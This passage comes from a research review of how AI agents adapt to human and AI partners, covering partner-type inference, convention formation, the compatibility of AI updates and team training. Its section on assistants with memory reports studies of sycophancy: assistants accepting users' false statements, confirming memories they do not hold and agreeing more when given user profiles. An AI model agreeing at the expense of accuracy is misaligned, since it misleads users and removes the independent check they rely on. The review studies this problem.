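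In a real task, nobody hands the AI a list of types. TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners*, builds its own list from recorded games between AI agents with varied habits:

1. A network learns to compress a stretch of an agent's play into a short list of numbers, from which it can predict the agent's next few moves.
2. An algorithm groups similar lists together, and each group becomes a type.
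3. A new agent trains with simulated partners of every type. During training it knows which type it is playing with, so it can learn a suitable response to each.
4. With a real partner, the agent uses every type to predict the next move. It gives more weight to the types that predict well and responds as it learned to respond to the leading one.

Ordinary Bayesian updating is slow to notice a change of partner. If the AI in the example sees twenty left turns in a row, it becomes so sure of the first type that a new pilot would have to turn right 16 times in a row before the second type looked more likely. TALENTS avoids this with a rule called fixed share. After each update, it takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among the $K$ types:

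$$w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, three right turns are enough. The drawback is that the AI never becomes completely certain about a partner who hasn't changed. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through simulated games, a version without the sharing step failed to switch and scored lower in the second half.

The researchers tested TALENTS in a version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. With 12 unfamiliar AI partners, it scored highest in three of four kitchens. In the fourth, where the cooks have separate duties, a simpler agent that had trained directly with the population of simulated partners did better. Many of those partners were unhelpful in that kitchen, so the TALENTS agent probably got too little reward in training to learn the job well.

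In the experiment, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds, one each with TALENTS, the plainer agent and GAMMA, the generative method from the previous section. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the other agents, and people found it more fluent and trustworthy than the plainer agent. GAMMA also trains with partners generated from compressed descriptions of play, so TALENTS's higher scores suggest that sorting partners into types and tracking them improves performance further.

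### Using the last few games as evidence

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Coordination Transformers, which adapt an agent to its partner without a list of partner types. The method uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, which can pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its internal settings.

Simulated cooks first received hidden preferences, such as a reward for standing still or a penalty for picking up dishes. Each cook trained jointly with a partner agent that learned the best response to it. The transformer was then trained on records from 36 such pairs. Given a few past games with one cook and the current situation, it learned to choose the action that cook's partner would choose.

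Every simulated cook has a dedicated teammate, so the experiment also measures how much of the benefit of joint training an adaptive agent can recover. The table gives each agent's score with unfamiliar cooks as a share of those cooks' scores with their own teammates. HSP is a population method that also uses cooks with hidden preferences.

| Kitchen | HSP | HSP with further training on the job | CooT |
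|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| Coordination Ring | 49% | 49% | 47% |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Counter Circuit | 23% | 22% | 30% |
| Bothway Coordination | 53% | 54% | 96% |
| All five | 44% | 44% | 57% |

The dedicated teammates correspond to D in the break-even formula, so the table is a rare comparison of D with versions of G. CooT recovered almost everything in one kitchen but less than a third in another, so joint training can still add a lot with partners like these.

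However, the dedicated teammates had far more practice with their partners than a person could provide. In the middle column, which is closer to what a real pair could do, the general agent continued its ordinary reinforcement learning with each new partner for 50 games, and its score barely changed. A realistic amount of joint practice may therefore close little of the gap unless the AI can learn from very few games.

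CooT learns quickly by this standard, making most of its improvement in the first 15 games. When Wang and colleagues suddenly swapped its partner for one with a different preference, it took between one and six games to reach its normal score with the new partner. CooT performed better as its history grew to five games but worse beyond that, a decline the researchers attribute to outdated information.

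Thirty-six people then played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT, 53.0 with MEP, 51.0 with an agent that copied the dedicated teammates' moves and 40.5 with HSP. Half of them chose CooT as the best partner. CooT's average was the least precise of the four (±9.5), so the size of its lead is uncertain. People also rated it only slightly more adaptive than MEP (3.1 to 2.9). HSP had scored a little higher than CooT in simulations of the same kitchen, so this is another case where results with AI partners were a poor guide to how agents would rank with people.

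### Finding out whether the partner can change

Like the steering method in the previous section, *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) is meant to stop an agent from accepting a partner's poor way of working. It starts from the fact that some partners can change and others can't. In the paper's example, a new chef joins a kitchen where everyone can chop and sauté but only some can use a specialised tool. The chef could accept the current division of work or suggest a better one, but the suggestion is useful only if the others have the skills for it.

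ConventionPlay trains agents at three levels, somewhat like NestRL. Agents at the lowest level learn by self-play, and each follows one convention. An algorithm then groups the agents that score well together. Each middle-level agent trains with a few of these groups but never all of them, so it can follow only some conventions. The final agent trains with partners from both levels and has to discover what each one can do.

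In one test, two players try to choose the same action on each of twenty turns, and some matches are worth more than others. When the partner was stuck on the least valuable action, most other methods started matching it within one to three turns. The ConventionPlay agent held out for three to six turns in case the partner switched to a better one.

These attempts can raise scores far more than they lower them. On a normalised scale, ConventionPlay scored 36.6 with partners that had one fixed convention, compared with 37.4 for Fictitious Co-Play. With partners that could follow several conventions, it scored 52.6 and Fictitious Co-Play scored 24.0. By these figures, trying for a better convention is worthwhile if more than about 3% of partners can adapt. Across three games in which some conventions were worth more than others, Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10 to 50% with adaptable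 partners and losses of up to 5% with fixed ones.

The largest differences came in a simulated manufacturing task. Agents trained by other methods often got stuck because they and their partners each waited for the other to commit first. The ConventionPlay agent had learned to make the first move by training with partners that also wait.

All the partners in these tests were AI agents. People can adapt too, as some did when the robot preferred the other bottle in Nikolaidis and colleagues' experiment. But a person who sees an AI choose the wrong action several times in a row may lose trust in it without realising that it is testing for something better. A failed attempt also loses only one turn in these games, but with payoffs like those in Lewis's example of the bold and cautious options, a few failures could cancel the benefit of many successful rounds.

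### Separating the task from the partner

Adapting to a new partner is easier if the AI knows which parts of its behaviour depend on the partner. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built this distinction into the agent's network. One part, the task module, is the same for every partner. The agent also has a separate partner module for each person or AI it works with. To choose an action, it multiplies the two modules' probabilities:

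$$\pi_i(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\,g^t(a\mid s)\,g^p_i(a\mid z)$$

Here $g^t$ is the task module's probability for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $g^p_i$ is the probability from the module for partner $i$. The task module also passes on a summary of the situation, $z$. Dividing by $Z_i$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are four levers and only levers 2 and 4 give a reward. The task module gives each of those two a probability of 0.5. Ana usually pulls lever 2, so the partner module for her gives it 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Multiplying the two modules' probabilities gives 0.35 for lever 2 and 0.05 for lever 4, so the agent pulls lever 2 with 88% probability. When Carla takes over, the agent starts a new partner module that gives every lever the same probability. It then tries levers 2 and 4 equally often and does not try the other two.

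This design does not stop the network from storing a partner's habits, such as Ana's preference for lever 2, in the task module. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training that grows as the task module's probabilities move away from the agent's average behaviour across all its partners. Ana's habits have little influence on an average over many partners. If she were the only partner, however, the average would reflect her habits alone, and the task module would learn them as if they were part of the task. An AI trained jointly with only one person therefore cannot distinguish that person's quirks from the demands of the task.

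The design should also help when the partner stays and the task changes, if people carry their conventions over. Shih and colleagues tested whether people do this with 23 pairs, who chose levers without communicating. Each pair had five tries at a first set of problems and then moved to a second set. Two of the new problems had two equally good levers. Pairs did much better on their first try when those were the same two levers as in an earlier problem than when the combination was new.

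In simulations of three very small tasks (the lever task, a block-placing task and a one-colour version of Hanabi), the divided network with the penalty generally adapted to new partners best. The model behind the method assumes that a partner's choice in one situation reveals nothing about their choice in another. TALENTS assumes the opposite, since it identifies a partner's type from a few moves and then predicts the rest. If people's habits are correlated across situations, an AI that ignores this will take longer than necessary to learn them.

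### How people talk to familiar and new partners

People make a similar separation when they talk. Psychologists study it with repeated reference games, in which one player describes a picture so that the other can pick it out from a set. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) describes a speaker who first calls an abstract figure "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand". After three to six repetitions, the description may shrink to "martini". Someone who missed the earlier rounds often can't understand these short forms.

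The first description is long because the speaker is hedging. Suppose a speaker has two words for a figure and thinks each has a 55% chance of meaning the right figure to the listener and a 45% chance of meaning the wrong one. If the speaker uses both, there is a 30% chance that both point to the right figure and a 20% chance that both point to the wrong one. Otherwise the words conflict, and the listener is no worse off than before. Adding the second word therefore cuts the risk of misleading the listener from 45% to 20%. Once the listener has chosen correctly a few times, the speaker can be confident in one word and drop the other.

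In 1992, Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark replaced the listener after six rounds with someone who had not heard the earlier descriptions. Speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. They evidently treated the short names as shared only with the first partner, and returning to long descriptions spared the newcomer much confusion. Listeners failed to understand only about 2% of the time across the whole experiment.

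But if people always started from scratch with every new partner, a private name could never become common vocabulary. Hawkins and colleagues propose that people hold beliefs both about what words mean to a particular partner and about what they mean to people in general. People start with the general beliefs when they meet a new partner. Their experience with each partner then changes the general beliefs, but only weakly at first, because one partner's habits might be peculiar to that partner.

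In one experiment, 92 people worked in groups of four. Each person paired with the other three in turn, for 16 rounds with each partner, to describe and identify the same four figures. Descriptions got shorter over the rounds with each partner and significantly longer when the partner changed. But the first descriptions given to each new partner also got shorter from one partner to the next. So people took the change of partner into account but did not start afresh each time.

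A simple formula, much simpler than Hawkins and colleagues' model, illustrates how such beliefs combine. After $n$ observations of a person, the estimate of what they will do is

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n}{n+k}\times\text{this person's average} + \frac{k}{n+k}\times\text{everyone's average}$$

With $k = 4$, the individual's record gets a weight of 0.2 after one observation and 0.8 after sixteen. Suppose 30% of pilots want their wingman close when they order it to "cover" them. If Carla gives the order once and wants the wingman close, the estimated probability that she will want it close next time rises only to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. If she wants it close in 15 of her first 16 orders, the estimate is 0.81.

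The right value of $k$ depends on how much people differ. If nearly all pilots mean the same thing by "cover", $k$ should be large, because one odd order from Carla is more likely to be a slip than a habit. It should be small if each pilot consistently uses the word in their own way. An AI has to work with several pilots to learn which is true, so partner exposure helps it even when it is getting to know just one person.

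### Assistants that remember a user

A language-model assistant that stores a user's preferences has general knowledge of people from its training and a record of that user in its memory. Research on such assistants has examined whether they form efficient conventions with a partner and whether knowing more about a user makes them too agreeable.

Language models tested in 2024 did not form such conventions on their own. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five models that could process images in repeated reference games. As a listener, GPT-4 improved over the game almost as people do. None of the models became more efficient as speakers, and GPT-4, Gemini and Claude used longer descriptions in later rounds. The stronger models shortened their descriptions and kept them consistent only when given detailed instructions to do so.

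Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, found the same problem in a text-only version of the game and trained two small models to overcome it. Their training examples came from television scripts, in which characters first refer to something at length and later more briefly. After training, one model shortened its descriptions by 26% over six rounds, from 42 characters to 31, and the other by 14%. People shortened theirs to about 17 characters, excluding about a third of the participants, many of whom seem to have thought they had to vary their descriptions.

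In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker in simulated games, with another model as the listener, rather than on television scripts. The speaker produced four descriptions of each picture, and the training favoured the shortest one that the listener understood. In games with people, the speaker's descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter while listeners' success rose by 16%. For abstract figures, the descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%.

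Both parts of the training goal were necessary. Descriptions became 7% longer over the game when Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only success, and listeners understood less when they rewarded only brevity. Commercial assistants learn largely from people's ratings of their answers, and earlier studies found that this kind of training makes answers longer. This may partly explain why the 2024 models did not shorten their descriptions. Much stronger models have come out since, so these results don't show how today's assistants behave.

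In the photograph and figure games, people did better with a speaker that used the history of the game, which is good evidence that remembered context can improve joint results. But that history covered only 20 turns, with constant feedback. A stored profile, by contrast, describes the person, often from conversations weeks earlier, and may not record which messages the person understood.

Users can also influence the assistant's vocabulary. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 69 people each worked with an agent to agree on names for objects that neither could observe completely. One kind of agent always accepted a proposed name if it fitted the agent's own observations better than its current name. It accepted a worse name with a probability equal to the ratio of the two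 fits, so a name that fitted half as well had a 50% chance. A second kind accepted every proposal, and a third rejected them all.

The first kind of agent produced names that reflected the two partners' combined information significantly better than names from an agent that relied only on its own observations. But it did not do significantly better than the agent that accepted everything. Agreeing with the person may do little harm when a name is only a convention.

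Agreement is more harmful when the person is wrong about a fact. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, distinguishes three forms: accepting a user's false statement, confirming a memory that is not in the assistant's records, and endorsing an exaggerated value judgement because it suits the user. In the second form, a pilot's assistant might wrongly confirm that it and the pilot agreed last week to skip a check.

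Personal information seems to increase sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models with and without added context. A one-paragraph profile that matched the user, placed directly before the question, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A profile that did not match made little difference, and a long series of unrelated science and coding questions slightly lowered the rate. The matching profile had less effect when 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of other text separated it from the question.

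The problem doesn't affect every model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that models agreed more when they had a memory profile of the user. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it built poor profiles. In GPT 5.1, context from the user did not increase sycophancy. Designers can therefore hope for personalisation without the extra agreement.

One way to do this, suggested by Shih and colleagues' division, is that the user's record could determine how the assistant interprets requests and words its answers, while the facts stay in the part that is the same for everyone. Without a separation like this, the assistant may learn the user's mistakes along with their vocabulary. The pair would then get along well, but the user would lose the kind of second opinion that flight crews depend on to catch errors.

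### When adaptation goes wrong

An AI with little data on a person has to rely on assumptions about people in general, so it will be wrong about the habits that set this person apart. Everyday habits show up within a few rounds. But a pilot may face an engine fire once in a career, and hundreds of routine flights will show how that pilot would react only if routine habits predict emergency ones.

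More data also can't make an inconsistent partner predictable. In the example with two types of pilot, even if the AI has identified the pilot as the first type with certainty, the probability of a left turn is only 80%. Lewis's bold option requires more than 90%, so it would not be justified however long the two flew together. An agreed call-out telling the AI which way the pilot will turn would solve the problem at once, so it could help more than any amount of observation.

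A partner outside the known types causes a different failure, because Bayes' rule compares only the types on the list. Suppose a pilot strictly alternates between left and right. Each pair of turns has a probability of 0.16 under the first type and 0.21 under the second. After 40 turns, the AI assigns more than 99% probability to the second type. It then predicts a right turn every time and is wrong half the time, even though the pilot's pattern is perfectly predictable.

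TALENTS acknowledges that its agent can adapt only to partners who resemble those in its training data. The agent's updating rule comes with a mathematical guarantee that its predictions will not be much worse than those of the best partner types on its list, but this guarantee is worth very little if none of those types predicts the partner well. An AI could at least track how often its leading type predicts correctly, and become more cautious or ask the person when that rate is too low.

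Adaptation can also fail because the person is adapting too. Hawkins and colleagues describe how this can happen after a misunderstanding. Suppose Ana says "the dancer" for one figure and the AI picks another. Ana has reason to think the AI uses the word for the second figure, while the AI has reason to think Ana uses it for the first. If both fully adopt the other's apparent meaning, Ana will use "the dancer" for the second figure next time and the AI will pick the first. In Hawkins and colleagues' simulations, pairs usually recovered because later choices broke the tie, but each extra failure could cause harm in dangerous work. NestRL avoids the problem in training by letting only one side learn at a time, and an AI on the job could similarly keep its habits fixed for several flights between updates.

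Mutual adaptation also makes it hard to tell whether the AI's adaptation helps. CooT's participants played eight rounds in a row with it, long enough to learn its habits too. Researchers could separate the two effects by freezing the AI's record of the person halfway through the rounds for a random half of the pairs. If those pairs keep improving as fast as the others, the person is doing most of the adapting.

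## When the person, the AI or the task changes

An AI that keeps learning about its partner can adjust to gradual changes. After an abrupt change, the person, the AI or both have false expectations, and the kind of errors that follow depends on whose expectations are wrong.

| What changes | Whose expectations become false | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's software | The person's | The person accepts bad advice, or keeps checking advice that has become reliable |
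| The person | The AI's, and the newcomer's if they are used to another AI | The AI acts confidently on habits the newcomer doesn't have |
| Nothing, but weeks pass without practice | Mostly the AI's, because the person has become rusty | The person reacts late or forgets a step the AI counts on |
| The task | Both | Both keep to the routine, or each waits for the other to abandon it |

### Updates to the AI

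*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has worked for a year with an AI that predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is 95% accurate, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she may make the wrong decision for some of those patients.

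To measure this problem, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score for a new version $h_2$ of an AI $h_1$:

$$C(h_1,h_2) = \frac{\sum_x A(x,h_1(x))\,A(x,h_2(x))}{\sum_x A(x,h_1(x))}$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the AI recommends the right action in case $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. It is 1 if the update introduces no new errors.

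An update can score high and still be dangerous. The doctor's new AI errs in only 2% of cases, so its score is 93/95, or 0.98, even if all those errors are new. But if a tenth of her patients are elderly and all the errors fall on them, the AI is now wrong about one elderly patient in five. The update fails a stricter test that Bansal and colleagues also define, which concerns a particular user. An update is locally compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it.

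In one experiment, online workers inspected boxes for defects with an AI named Marvin. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so nobody could learn to judge the boxes. But workers could learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could also have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average.

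After 75 of the 150 boxes, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers the update was compatible, and Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. For others the update was incompatible, and Marvin began to fail on boxes it had previously got right. The compatible update improved the team's results, but workers with the incompatible update did worse than workers whose Marvin never improved.

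The payoffs explain why a better AI could do so much harm. A worker who knew exactly when to trust the old Marvin earned 3.2 cents per box on average, and perfect knowledge of the new one would raise that only to 3.4. If the worker kept the old rule and all the new errors fell on boxes the worker trusted, the worker would accept 80 out of 100 boxes, of which 65 would be right and 15 wrong, and earn 20 cents in total, or 0.2 cents per box. The update could therefore raise the worker's average by 0.2 cents or lower it by 3. Real workers noticed the losses and learned the new pattern, so the damage was partly temporary. A doctor who finds out months later whether a prediction was right would learn much more slowly.

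Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000 to predict whether convicts would reoffend, borrowers would default or patients would die in hospital. The new versions were all better at telling the two outcomes apart, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The models were small and the data increased 25-fold, so these scores are weak evidence of how much a current system changes between versions. But the cause doesn't depend on size. Training that rewards only accuracy doesn't specifically reward the new version for being right on the same cases as the old one.

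To calculate the score for a language-model assistant, a developer would first need someone to judge whether each answer was acceptable. Users also form expectations that the score doesn't measure, such as how the assistant will interpret an ambiguous request. An updated assistant could answer every factual question as well as before but interpret "tidy up this report" differently.

One remedy is to penalise new errors during training:

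$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

$L$ is the usual penalty for errors, and $D$ applies it again, but only to cases the old version got right. If $\lambda_c$ is 1, an error on one of those cases is penalized twice as much as the same error on a case the old version got wrong. In the three prediction tasks, developers could avoid some new errors with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could reduce performance a lot.

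Co-training has an advantage when the AI changes, because an AI with one partner only has to stay reliable where that partner relies on it. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each one trusts the AI to do, so it has to avoid new errors everywhere.

But an update can also damage what the AI knows about the person. In Shih and colleagues' divided network, each partner module uses a summary from the task module. Retraining the task module may change that summary, so every partner module could need retraining too. A profile written in ordinary language should be easier to carry over to the new version of the AI, though that version may interpret it differently.

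### A new person, or the same person with new habits

Even an experienced replacement, like those in Bedwell's experiment, brings habits that the AI didn't encounter in training. If the AI then makes a mistake, people will be tempted to blame the newcomer, because the same AI worked well with their predecessor.

This can happen even when the same person stays. Nikolaidis (2014), in *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques*, tested the plans that robots had learned by cross-training with people in the screw-and-drill task. The plans were not robust when the person's behaviour changed after training. A robot's plan can therefore stop suiting a worker who hurts a wrist or finds a quicker method.

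Nikolaidis's solution was to treat the person's preference as hidden and have the robot infer it from what the person does. In tests using data from the cross-training experiment, the resulting plans held up as people's behaviour departed further from what the robot had learned.

### Weeks without practice

Little research covers how teams lose skills. Arthur, Naber and colleagues searched for work since 2012 on skill decay and found 67 papers about individuals and three about teams (*A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, 2024).

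They then trained 81 students in 27 three-person teams on a simulated oil rig disaster. The players used three rig workers, three helicopters and three boats to rescue survivors and shut off oil valves. In team missions, each member controlled one kind of unit. In solo missions, one person controlled all nine units. Each mission lasted ten minutes and was worth up to 600 points.

The students trained for five hours over two days, stayed away for an average of 73 days, and then came back for a two-hour session with the same teammates.

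| Average score | End of training | First mission after the break | End of the return session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 279 | 211 | 299 |
| Individuals | 141 | 86 | 162 |

Team scores fell less after the break when each member played a solo mission before the first team mission. The ten teams that went straight into a team mission scored 93 points (45%) lower than before the break, while the 17 teams that started with solo missions scored 35 points (15%) lower. Solo scores fell by about 54 points in either order.

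The 17 teams may have forgotten just as much, since their members had ten minutes of practice before the first team mission. The result suggests that much of the 93-point loss came from individuals forgetting how the task worked, which they could fix without their teammates. A solo mission also made everyone practise the other members' jobs. Arthur and colleagues call for a replication because they had not set out to test the order of the missions and ten teams is a small group.

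Drone-crew experiments from 2013, which Arthur and colleagues summarise, found a different pattern in what teams lose. Coordination decayed within ten weeks, though it soon recovered. Differences in how members interacted accounted for more of the lost performance than differences in individual skill. The drone task may depend more on the timing of messages.

A pilot will forget some things during a ten-week break, but the AI's model of the pilot will stay the same. The AI could allow for this with the fixed-share rule from TALENTS, which moves a little weight back to other types of partner. Applying the rule at 5% for each week apart would leave about 60% of the original weights after ten weeks and spread the rest equally across the types. The pilot, meanwhile, could practise in a simulator with a copy of the AI, which would be impossible with a human teammate.

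### Practising with disruptions

If the task changes, both partners' expectations can be wrong at once. Perturbation training prepares teams for this by restricting how members can interact during practice, so they have to find other ways to coordinate. For example, if a drone crew's navigator can't reach the pilot, the photographer has to tell the pilot the next target.

*Training adaptive teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) compared perturbation training with two older methods: cross-training, in which teammates learn one another's jobs, and procedural training, which drills a standard routine. Twenty-six teams each received one of the three kinds of training and flew nine simulated drone missions, three of which tested how well they adapted to new situations.

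Teams with perturbation training did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. In one test, cross-trained teams had the highest average. Cross-training also increased members' knowledge of how to work together. Procedural training produced the least adaptive teams. Knowing a teammate's job apparently helps less than practising how to work around a broken link.

An earlier report on the experiment, *Knowledge training versus process training* (Gorman, Cooke and colleagues, 2007), found the advantage of perturbation training under high workload. The experiment averaged fewer than nine teams per method, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. It also did not test teams with new partners.

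Failures during missions don't necessarily have the same benefit. *Can Autonomy be a Good Team Player?* (Cooke, 2019), a keynote, describes an experiment in which just over 20 crews flew ten missions with a researcher who posed as an AI pilot. The crews overcame 65% of equipment failures and 64% of failures in which the "AI" misunderstood them. Over the missions, they got better at handling equipment failures but worse at handling misunderstandings, and their trust in the AI fell. The failures varied from mission to mission, so later ones may have been harder. Crews may also learn little from a misunderstanding if they never find out what the AI had understood.

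In human-robot perturbation training, both the person and the robot have to learn from the disruptions. The National Academies cite work by Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017), which led to computational models that let people and robots develop joint strategies. To benefit from the training, a robot must recognise what a new problem has in common with the disruptions it has practised. Otherwise it learns only a separate routine for each disruption.

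In simulations of Overcooked, state blocking, which also disrupts routines, made agents much better at working with unfamiliar partners. But Gessler and colleagues' more varied practice hardly helped where agents had invented private signals. A pilot and an AI that practise with disruptions may likewise become good at handling surprises without their shorthand becoming any easier for others to understand.

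### Changing the partners

Rotating partners exposes private signals directly, because a new partner won't understand them. Cooke's keynote also describes an experiment on changing crew members, with 117 people in 39 drone crews. The members of each crew began as strangers and flew five 40-minute missions together. After a break of either 3–5 or 10–13 weeks, about half returned to the same crew and the others joined people from different crews. Everyone then flew three more missions.

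Crews that stayed together kept up their performance after the shorter break, but mixed crews did not. After 10–13 weeks, even the crews that had stayed together did worse than before, so familiarity no longer protected them. The researchers assessed the quality of teamwork separately and found that it improved in the mixed crews but not in the intact ones, although what members knew had not changed.

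The loss need not last long. Cooke reports that new crews in this task reach their best performance after about four missions, or less than three hours together. Experienced people who change crews may need even less time, since they already know their jobs.

Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke (2010), in *Team coordination dynamics*, go further and argue that mixed crews are more adaptive than intact ones. They set up unexpected "roadblocks" for both kinds of crew and tracked the timing of their coordination. The mixed crews' timing was more stable, meaning roughly that small disturbances tended to die out instead of growing. Crews with more stable timing also overcame more roadblocks.

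This evidence is indirect. Conventional measures did not pick up the differences between the two kinds of crew, and stable coordination isn't always a good sign. When Cooke and colleagues compared human and AI pilots, the crews with the AI had the most stable coordination but were the least efficient at photographing targets. Cooke concludes that stability has a "sweet spot", so a change of partners might help a crew that is too unstable but do nothing for one that is already rigid.

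Rotation preserves the benefits of joint practice only if people and AIs get better at working with strangers. In the earlier invented example, a pilot scores 80 with their own AI, 55 with somebody else's and 70 with a general AI. If the pilot flies with another pilot's AI one time in five and nobody learns anything from it, the average falls from 80 to 75.

Now suppose the pilot and the AIs do learn from it, so that the score with a stranger rises to 65 while the score with the pilot's own AI slips to 78. The average is 75.4, hardly better than before. The benefit appears when the pilot's own AI is unavailable, because the pilot now scores 65 instead of 55. If the AI is available for a share $p$ of flights, the three policies average:

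- **Permanent pairs:** $55 + 25p$
- **Rotation on one available flight in five:** $65 + 10.4p$
- **A general AI:** 70

With these numbers, the general AI is best when $p$ is below about 48%, rotation is best when it is between about 48% and 68%, and permanent pairs are best when it is higher.

No experiment has measured how much rotating partners during training raises a person's score with a stranger. Variety seemed to help the ambulance recruits, but the students who changed radio-building groups gained nothing from having practised in a group. In Cooke's experiment, the crews changed only once. A third session in which everyone joined strangers would show whether the mixed crews had become better at adjusting to new teammates.

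The AI can do much of its rotation overnight with simulated pilots, and it should lose little of what it knows about its own pilot if it stores that knowledge separately. The pilot has to spend time working with unfamiliar AIs, though some of that could be in a simulator.

### When an outsider has to take over

Sometimes a third person has to take over with no time to practice, for example because the pilot is ill or another service needs the drone. This person has to predict what an AI adapted to someone else will do, perhaps during the emergency that forced the handover.

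Like the observers who scored the fixed tanker crews, a supervisor who only checks the pair's work may be unable to tell a harmless shortcut from a forgotten step. Messages can also look normal when something is badly wrong. In Cooke's experiment with simulated failures, only 41% of crews overcame a hijacking in which the AI pilot's reports stayed normal. The supervisor needs both a key to the pair's shorthand and position data that doesn't come from the AI.

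Written conventions would help with both jobs. Cooke describes a script for doctors who lead resuscitation teams, from Sandra Hinski's 2017 dissertation. The doctors studied it for five to ten minutes before a practice emergency. The script lists each expected step and what the leader should do if that step doesn't happen. If the nurse does not offer a brief history, the leader asks for it. If a drug or shock is more than ten seconds late, the leader tells the responsible person to give it.

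A human-AI pair could keep a similar record. For each convention, it would list the signal, what each side does next, how long to wait and what to do if nothing happens. "Cover" might mean that the aircraft moves to the left within five seconds, and that the pilot repeats the order in full if it doesn't. An AI that stores habits separately for each partner could draft the record by finding the situations where its predictions for Ana differ most from its predictions for pilots in general. Ana would have to correct the draft, since the AI may have misread her, and she may rely on some of its habits that it hasn't recorded.

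A developer can test how much such a record preserves by giving it to people who have never worked with the AI. With the invented scores, if strangers score 55 without the record and 70 with it, the record closes 15 points of the 25-point gap between strangers and the original partner. The other 10 points may come from coordination that people can't learn from a document, like that of the ring-and-wire pairs.

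A written record also takes time to read, and a pilot who takes over in an emergency may have only a few seconds. The pair should use the same words as everyone else for anything an outsider might need to understand that quickly, such as an order to break off an attack, even if a private signal would be faster.
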